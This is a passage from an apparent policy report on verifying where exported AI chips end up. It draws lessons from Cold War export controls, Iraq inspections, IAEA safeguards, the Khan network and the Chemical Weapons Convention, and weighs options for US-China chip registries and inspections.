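The system was much weaker against trade that nobody reported. Iraq had created front companies in 1991 to get around the sanctions. UN inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. In January 2003 their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines for its missiles despite the sanctions. UNSCOM (1999) was also still waiting for several foreign governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought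 for its earlier weapons programmes.

The mechanism also never operated in the conditions it was meant for. Its designers expected ordinary trade to resume and notices to replace permission, but a UN committee had to approve Iraq's dual-use purchases until sanctions ended in 2003. Nobody knows how well matching the notices would have worked with a much larger volume of trade.

### Nuclear safeguards and the sites Iraq did not declare

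Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras.

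The basic calculation is a stocktake. For any site, the material unaccounted for (*MUF*) is

*MUF* = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends with a measured stock of 97 kg, then 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for a first nuclear weapon. Some of the difference may be measurement error, because plants handle the material as liquids and powders. A data centre operator could do the same calculation for chips without measurement error by counting serial numbers.

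The calculation covers only material and sites that a government has declared. Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990 they confirmed that all of Iraq's declared reactor fuel was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not visit, and building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which it had not declared. The inspectors found the programme only after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had given them far greater powers.

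The IAEA could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but the government could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. In 1997 the IAEA's board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a country can add to its safeguards. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit some locations with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

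The protocol also requires exporting countries to report shipments of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter, including the intended location of use. If the IAEA asks, the importing country must confirm what the exporter reported. This takes much less paperwork than requiring two notices for every deal, and the importer doesn't know in advance which shipments the IAEA will ask about.

About 140 countries have an Additional Protocol in force. Adopting one is voluntary, and countries can stop cooperating. Iran applied the protocol from January 2016 as part of its nuclear deal with six powers, but stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions.

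China has fewer obligations because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state and doesn't require it to accept safeguards. It has let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites since 1989, but it controls which ones. In 2002 it became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Under that protocol, China mainly reports on its nuclear dealings, including trade, with countries that do not have nuclear weapons.

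### The Khan network's factory in Malaysia

The safeguards system focused on nuclear material and the sites that held it. From the late 1980s to 2003, a network run by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold designs and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Much of the equipment passed through workshops and ports that held no nuclear material.

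The network's commercial centre was Dubai, a busy transit port where traders could receive goods, change the paperwork and ship them on. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based there, arranged for a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, to make centrifuge parts. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found containers of the parts bound from Dubai to Libya.

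Malaysia's police investigated and published their findings in 2004, but the company faced no charges. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports, so making the parts and sending them to Dubai was not an offence in itself. The United Arab Emirates had no such law either. Inspectors verifying Malaysia's declared nuclear material would have had nothing to check at the factory.

The case changed the law in both countries. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports, transit and trans-shipment of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. The Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

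Malaysia took almost seven years after the *BBC China* interdiction to pass a general law, but in 2025 it could extend that law to AI chips with a single announcement. The Khan case also shows how much a transit state's cooperation depends on the goods. Few governments wanted to defend a centrifuge factory for Libya, but many people in Malaysia see nothing wrong with selling a server to a Chinese company.

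### The Chemical Weapons Convention's matching declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides the best evidence of what happens when importers and exporters both report the same trade. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors, which have few civilian uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses in larger amounts.

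Each member tells the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) every year how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each other country. OPCW staff compare the importer's figures with the exporter's. They record a discrepancy if the amounts differ by more than a set threshold, or if one country reports a trade above the threshold and the other reports nothing, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

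The two sides' declarations usually don't match. For 2019, members declared 817 transfers above the threshold, of which 581, or 71 per cent, showed discrepancies. For 2023, the figure was 567 of 807, or 70 per cent, according to OPCW (2025). In the years between, the organisation had tried to help members reduce the number of discrepancies.

Innocent mistakes can easily produce a discrepancy. In an example from OPCW (2022), country A declares exports to country B of 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and 11 tonnes of another. Country B declares imports of 20 tonnes of the first and 32 tonnes of the second. The threshold for a discrepancy is 30 tonnes, so the 35-tonne gap for the first chemical counts and the 21-tonne gap for the second does not. If B's officials find that they listed 21 tonnes of the first chemical as the second, they correct B's declaration to 41 and 11 tonnes. The gap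 for the first chemical falls to 14 tonnes and is no longer a discrepancy.

With so many false alarms, a discrepancy is weak evidence of diversion. If 2 per cent of transfers involved diversion (an illustrative figure), every diverted transfer produced a discrepancy, and so did 70 per cent of the honest ones, the probability that a transfer with a discrepancy involved diversion would be

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.70) ≈ 2.8 per cent.

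Checking the discrepancies would hardly be better than checking transfers at random.

Matching works much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. Members must notify the OPCW of each transfer in advance and declare it afterwards. They declared 29 transfers for 2023, and the sender and receiver had both notified and declared 28 of them. With one false alarm in 29, the probability in the same calculation would rise to about 37 per cent. The number of transfers is tiny, and the countries involved presumably take great care with nerve agents, but the contrast suggests that a chip scheme should match individual shipments in advance, as Resolution 1051 did, rather than rely on annual totals.

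The same OPCW report gives two governments' counts of the same objects. Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War and is now responsible for destroying them. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 of these items and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12. The two governments handle the finds together, and China wants the weapons destroyed, so both have a reason to count accurately.

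Before exporting a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member must obtain an end-use certificate from that country's government. In the certificate, the government states what the chemical is for, how much the country is buying and who will use it, and promises that nobody will transfer it again or use it for weapons. Seven members exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members in 2023. A non-member signs because it wants the chemical, and OPCW inspectors have no right to visit and check whether it kept its promise.

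Inspections provide some check on declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, covering about 4 per cent of the 5,072 sites open to inspection. It visited 39 per cent of the Schedule 1 sites but only 3 per cent of the Schedule 3 sites. Three inspections went to plants that turned out not to qualify, because of errors in their declarations. Collecting the data also burdens governments. The British authorities contact about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

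Members accept these obligations partly because every other member has the same ones, and partly because the convention restricts chemical trade with countries that stay outside. Syria instead joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and its declaration was badly incomplete. The OPCW raised 26 issues about it over the following decade and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six warfare agents. The government that had written the declarations fell in December 2024, which created the best chance of a full account.

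### Where chips are different

The table compares the four regimes, with the Khan network as the main failure over transit.

| Regime | What the importing state did | Why it agreed | How the arrangement failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Certified the import in advance and confirmed delivery | Shared aims, American aid and access to Western goods | Borax reached the Soviet bloc through non-members and unbroken transit |
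| Resolution 1051 | Notified every dual-use import and admitted inspectors without notice | Sanctions and the threat of force | Iraq obstructed inspectors and imported rocket engines outside the system |
| Nuclear safeguards | Accounted for nuclear material and opened declared sites | Civilian nuclear technology and assurance about neighbours | Iraq enriched uranium in undeclared buildings; the Khan network made and shipped parts in countries with weak export laws |
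| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared yearly imports and accepted inspections | The same duties for every member, and access to trade | Importers and exporters disagree on about 70 per cent of larger transfers; Syria hid part of its programme |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends modelling chip security on the controls for fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because every AI chip has a serial number and many have a secret key that can prove their identity, whereas one tonne of borax or thionyl chloride looks like any other. A certificate for 1,000 chips could list each one, so an inspection would expose the German delegate's trick of using one certificate for a different batch of identical goods.

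The small size of AI chips makes them much harder to track. The milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union were two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes each, yet officials still disputed where they were. An AI chip on its circuit board fits in a backpack. It also emits no radiation and leaves no chemical traces, so inspectors at a border or outside a building cannot use the kind of environmental sampling that exposed secret nuclear work.

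There are also far more chips to track. The OPCW struggles to reconcile about 800 large chemical transfers a year. The H200s in Hong Kong in November 2026 would fill about 75,000 eight-chip servers, and Chinese companies had ordered another 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful cards. The volume matters less if inspectors only need to catch large-scale diversion. Losing eight chips is not an emergency the way losing eight kilograms of plutonium is, so chip inspectors can check a sample and tolerate small gaps.

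Resale is harder to deal with. Reactor fuel usually stays at one site for years under seal, and a factory uses up most of the chemicals it buys. A chip can pass through several resellers before anyone installs it, and afterwards its user can change every day without the chip moving. CoCom's procedure ended when customs confirmed delivery, but the most important changes in who owns or uses a chip may happen later. A government that has only promised to prevent re-export has no duty to report those changes.

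Chips also lose their value quickly. An AI chip is most valuable for perhaps three to five years, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years and the monitoring of Iraq was to continue indefinitely. Chip tracking can therefore stop sooner, but investigators need the evidence faster. The OPCW compared declarations of 2023 trade during 2024 and published the totals in November 2025. On that schedule, investigators could learn that a shipment of chips was missing after the next generation was already on sale.

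Chip tracking differs from these regimes most in who receives the goods. CoCom relied on certificates from allies and a few countries outside the Soviet bloc, never on one from Moscow or Beijing. That makes it a reasonable precedent for Singapore, Malaysia or the Emirates, which could certify imports and report re-exports, but a poor one for chips whose final destination is China. The Security Council could not repeat Resolution 1051 for China, which can veto any of its resolutions. Hendrycks and his co-authors base their comparison with uranium on a narrower goal, keeping chips from terrorists and small pariah states. The United States and China might both want that, and could compare records of chips passing to third countries without either opening its own data centres.

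China has accepted intrusive checks when other countries accepted them too. It lets OPCW inspectors into its chemical plants under the same rules that apply to American plants. The Chip Security Act would give Chinese officials no reciprocal right to count the chips in a data centre in Virginia.

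## Tracking arrangements that include the receiving government

Under the Chip Security Act, exporters would report to BIS, but the receiving government would not. A two-sided arrangement would add that government's records of what its customs officers admitted, what is in storage and what its factories made. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect such records, mostly for a future agreement in which the United States and China would both limit AI development.

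### Enforcing export rules and verifying an agreement

BIS enforces export rules that the US government wrote and China never accepted. It looks for chips held by unauthorised users and penalises companies. Under a mutual agreement, both governments would accept the same limit on computing power and open their own sites to inspection. The evidence would have to cover every relevant chip, including those in American data centres and those that China makes itself. Refusing an inspection could then breach the agreement, whereas today a refusal by China breaks no commitment on computing power.

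Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a chance to test methods that a later agreement would need. The technology would carry over, since serial-number checks and timed replies work the same way in both cases. But enforcement and an agreement would conflict over the smuggled chips already in China. An agreement would need the chips' owners to declare them, while BIS would want to use the declarations to find and punish the sellers. If Beijing expected that, it would probably leave the chips undeclared. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips already in China, which Congress could find hard to accept.

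### Matching export and import declarations

In the simplest two-sided design, both governments report the same shipments. The exporting government lists the serial numbers of the chips that left. The importing government reports which chips customs admitted and which are still in bonded storage, where goods wait before they clear customs. Matching individual shipments should avoid most of the kind of false alarms that come from comparing annual totals in the chemical trade.

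The US government would also have to share its export records. American exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings, but the government keeps them from the public for commercial and national security reasons. In exchange for its own figures, the importing government would get a list of shipments that could reveal chips entering the country without its approval.

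Suppose the exporting government declares 100,000 chips shipped, the importing government declares 20,000 admitted, and inspectors count 70,000 in bonded storage. That leaves

100,000 − 20,000 − 70,000 = 10,000 chips

that neither the customs figure nor the count explains. Several innocent and less innocent explanations fit.

| What may have happened to the 10,000 | Record that would decide | Who holds it |
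|---|---|---|
| They are still on the way | Tracking data and the air waybill | The carrier |
| They never left, or the importer sent them back | Packing records; American import records | The exporter; US customs |
| Customs recorded 1,250 eight-chip servers as ordinary computers | Customs entries for those servers, with serial numbers | The importing government |
| They are in a warehouse that the inspectors did not visit | Arrival and storage records | The warehouse companies |
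| Someone took them into the country without approval | The warehouse's release log, then an inventory at the buyer's site | The warehouse company; the buyer |
| Someone sent them to a third country | The release log, then that country's import records | The warehouse company; the third country |

The most useful record to request first is the list of serial numbers that arrived. If the 10,000 chips are not on it, investigators can turn to the carrier and the exporter. If they are, the release log should show who collected them and when. The log could be false, so distinguishing the last two explanations may require evidence from where the chips ended up. The difference matters because a licensed buyer that brought in its own chips without approval may have broken only the importing country's rules, while sending them to a third country without an American licence would probably be diversion.

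Totals alone can also understate the gap. If customs had recorded 5,000 chips as admitted while they were still in the warehouse, both figures would include them. The two governments would then have accounted for only 85,000 different chips, and 15,000 would be missing. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the double count.

An importing government that wanted to hide the gap could declare 30,000 chips admitted, and the totals would balance. Inspectors could easily catch the lie if they were allowed to pick serial numbers from the admitted list and see those chips. A third of the chips on the list would be missing, so ten random checks would have a 98 per cent chance (1 − (2/3)<sup>10</sup>) of finding at least one missing chip. Without those checks, the false figure might go undetected for years.

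### A shared chip registry

Matched declarations cover chips in trade, whereas a registry would track them for as long as they are in use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry, records of each change of custody, and checks on buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

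*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would require each government to declare the sites that hold its AI chips and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers, outside a monitored site. In exchange for declaring its chips, China would see where the American ones were.

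Inspectors could catch a false entry by visiting the site and counting the chips. They could also catch chips left off the register, because any large group of unregistered chips would break the treaty wherever it came from. Under export rules alone, the same chips might have been imported lawfully before the controls took effect, and BIS would have to establish their history.

Finding unregistered chips is the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily show which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about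 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

A smaller site could still carry out a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the draft treaty would ban. A hidden data centre with 9,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could complete one in a little over three days. At that scale, outside detection can't replace an honest declaration by the host government, though whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might reveal a dishonest one.

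### Auditors acceptable to both sides

Neither government is likely to welcome the other's officials into its data centres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using private auditors accredited by BIS, but Beijing has little reason to trust them more than it trusts BIS. A two-sided scheme would need either firms accredited by both governments or pairs of auditors, one chosen by each government, who count the same racks and sign the same result.

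The data centre would show the auditors its full inventory. They would tell the foreign government only whether the sampled chips were present, so it would not see the customer list or floor plan. The host government would learn if a company had more chips than its regulators had approved. Counting the chips would expose a false inventory, but a bribed or frightened auditor is harder to detect. Each government could reduce that risk by having a second pair of auditors repeat some audits without telling the first pair which ones. Auditors working in China would also need written protection from its laws on supply-chain investigations and on giving data to foreign authorities.

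Both governments also have to accept the equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe checking what chips were used for by rerunning part of the declared work in another data centre. Both governments would have to trust that data centre not to leak anything, which the report calls "a tall order". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They expect finding arrangements acceptable to both to take more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry.

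### Monitoring domestic chip factories

None of these designs accounts for a chip that goes straight from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without anyone registering it. The factory would have to report its output, and inspectors could compare the report with the silicon it processed:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work / dies per chip

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers for AI chips. Each wafer holds 80 dies, half of them work, and each chip uses two. The factory should have made enough dies for 200,000 chips. If it declares 150,000, it has either hidden 50,000 or had a worse year than it admitted, since the lower figure would be correct if only 37.5 per cent of the dies worked. (All these figures are illustrative.)

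A government that wanted to hide chips could understate the share of dies that worked. To check, inspectors could test samples from the production line. They could also count chips at the packaging plant, where workers join the dies to their memory and the number of finished chips no longer depends on the failure rate. Inspectors could also compare the declared number of chips with memory deliveries. If a plant received enough high-bandwidth memory for 200,000 chips and has none left, a declaration of 150,000 is suspicious.

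Koopmanschap and Barten find production tracking in six of the eight proposals but inspections of chip factories in only three. They consider tracking feasible because production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

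This is a good argument for counting chips once the governments have agreed, but it is less helpful for getting their consent. China's production is concentrated too, mainly at SMIC, but SMIC answers to the Chinese government. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fallback of halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but this would also depend on that government closing its own plant.

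In return for access to SMIC, China could ask for the same information about American customers' orders at TSMC. That information would be valuable because Nvidia's chips provide far more computing power than Huawei's. Providing it would be awkward, though, because TSMC's most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan, whose government would have to agree to an arrangement negotiated with Beijing.

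### What the proposals assume about consent

Most verification papers start from the assumption that governments have already decided to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume strong political support and conclude that verification is probably feasible, but only with "some participation from monitored countries". They recognise that a government might use all the resources of a state to cheat, so they do not assume that its cooperation would be honest.

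Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China, which would both be inspected and serve as the main inspectors. Each would keep independent means of checking the other, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips. Other countries would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and face sanctions if they refused. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues also do not assume that governments are ready, but describe what a pause in AI development would require if they were.

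Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, stating that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "are not assessed". That scope is reasonable for a technical paper, but when they judge the tracking of new chips feasible, they leave out the difficulty that has mattered most in China, where officials have refused inspectors and kept licensed chips waiting in Hong Kong.

Domestic chip production also raises a problem for the strategy in Scher and Thiergart. They suggest that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would make verification easier because fewer governments would need to take part. The strategy works for countries that cannot make their own chips, but China can, and the controls have given it another reason to expand production. Export controls may therefore leave fewer chips in other countries but create a second supply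 chain that outsiders cannot inspect without Beijing's permission.

### When a receiving government would cooperate

A receiving government has two main things to gain from sharing its records: a more secure supply of chips (*S*), and assurance about what its rivals are doing (*A*). Against these it has to weigh the exposure of its own capacity (*E*) and greater dependence on a foreign supplier (*D*). It has a reason to cooperate if

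*S* + *A* > *E* + *D*

Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms, but they help explain why countries behave differently. The Emirates need many more American licences to fill their planned AI campus, so *S* is large. They already depend on American suppliers and have no domestic chip industry whose output they need to hide. Malaysia is in a similar position, although Chinese tenants would value a host that kept their names private.

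For China, *S* is smaller than it looks, because Washington has been offering H200s and Beijing has refused to admit most of them. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An offer of Blackwells might be worth more to Beijing, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice for Washington between a transactional approach to China and tougher enforcement, and expects a policy between the two. A transactional policy would at least let American negotiators ask for import records in exchange for chips.

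Under one-sided tracking, *A* is zero for China because no Chinese official learns anything about American data centres. This is probably the best reason to expect China to cooperate more with a mutual agreement than with export enforcement. If Chinese leaders feared that an American company was about to build a system much more powerful than any of theirs, they could value a verified limit on that company's chips more than several hundred thousand H200s.

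Exposing information about its chips is a serious drawback for the receiving government. China has already announced a figure for its total computing power, so the total can't be very secret. But a registry would also reveal where the chips are and who made them, and factory records would show whether memory or processors were holding production back. Washington could use that information to target its next round of export controls. The locations are also sensitive because data centres could be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They recommend transparency about data centres to keep that situation stable, but a military planner could just as easily use the information to choose targets.

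Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. A credible threat, such as tighter limits on chip supplies, might change China's decision by making refusal more harmful to it. But the threat would also confirm China's fear of depending on American suppliers, and Washington could use production records shared under the deal to see how much damage a later threat could do. Goldstein and Salib's first point is more useful for designing an agreement, because a limit that froze the current American lead would give Beijing a permanent reason to hide chips.

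### The US-China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. President Trump discussed AI with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, around the time that *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the talks.

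After Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange is scheduled for no later than November.

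Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An inspectorate with a right to enter American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.

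The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

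The two summits appear to have settled nothing on verification. The published accounts contain no agreement to count chips, exchange customs records or admit inspectors. The two governments discuss tariffs through the new Board of Trade, but it covers only non-sensitive goods, which excludes advanced chips. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for H200s as the country tried to develop its own chips. Demand may have fallen, or companies may still want the chips but be unable to get permission to import them. Washington lacks the purchase requests that could settle the question, which are in Beijing.

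### Whether importers would ever share the data

Sceptics who think importers will never hand over such records can point to China's unpublished import procedure, classified inspection terms and data laws. The records would also be most useful to the US government, which is trying to restrict China's chip supply. The US government has shown no interest in letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

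Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact requires shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, not trust. In her view, each side has reason to hold back only if it is confident that the other is constrained too. A government would then share its records because it could not otherwise see its rival's. China already accepts chemical weapons inspections on equal terms with the United States, which is evidence that it does not reject all foreign inspection on principle.

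Governments could check each other's chip registries without exchanging them in full. Each could give the other a digital fingerprint of its registry, a short code calculated from the list that would change if anyone altered an entry but would not reveal the entries. When inspectors picked a site at random, the host would disclose only the entries for that site, and the inspectors could confirm that they matched the code and the chips in the building. If the host changed those entries after learning which site had been picked, they would no longer match the code.

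The sceptics are probably right about arrangements to enforce American export rules, because Beijing would be giving BIS valuable information and getting little back. Their case against a mutual limit is weaker, though it will remain untested until Washington offers access to its own sites.

The H200s in Hong Kong could be used for an easier trial. BIS could send Chinese customs the serial numbers of the chips it had licensed, and customs could say whether each one had entered the mainland with approval. Beijing would disclose little beyond the number admitted, which journalists have already roughly reported. If the two governments also counted the chips in storage, both would learn which ones had left without approval. But nobody could detect a false "yes" for a missing chip without visiting the buyer, so even this exchange would eventually need an inspector whom Beijing was willing to let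 in.
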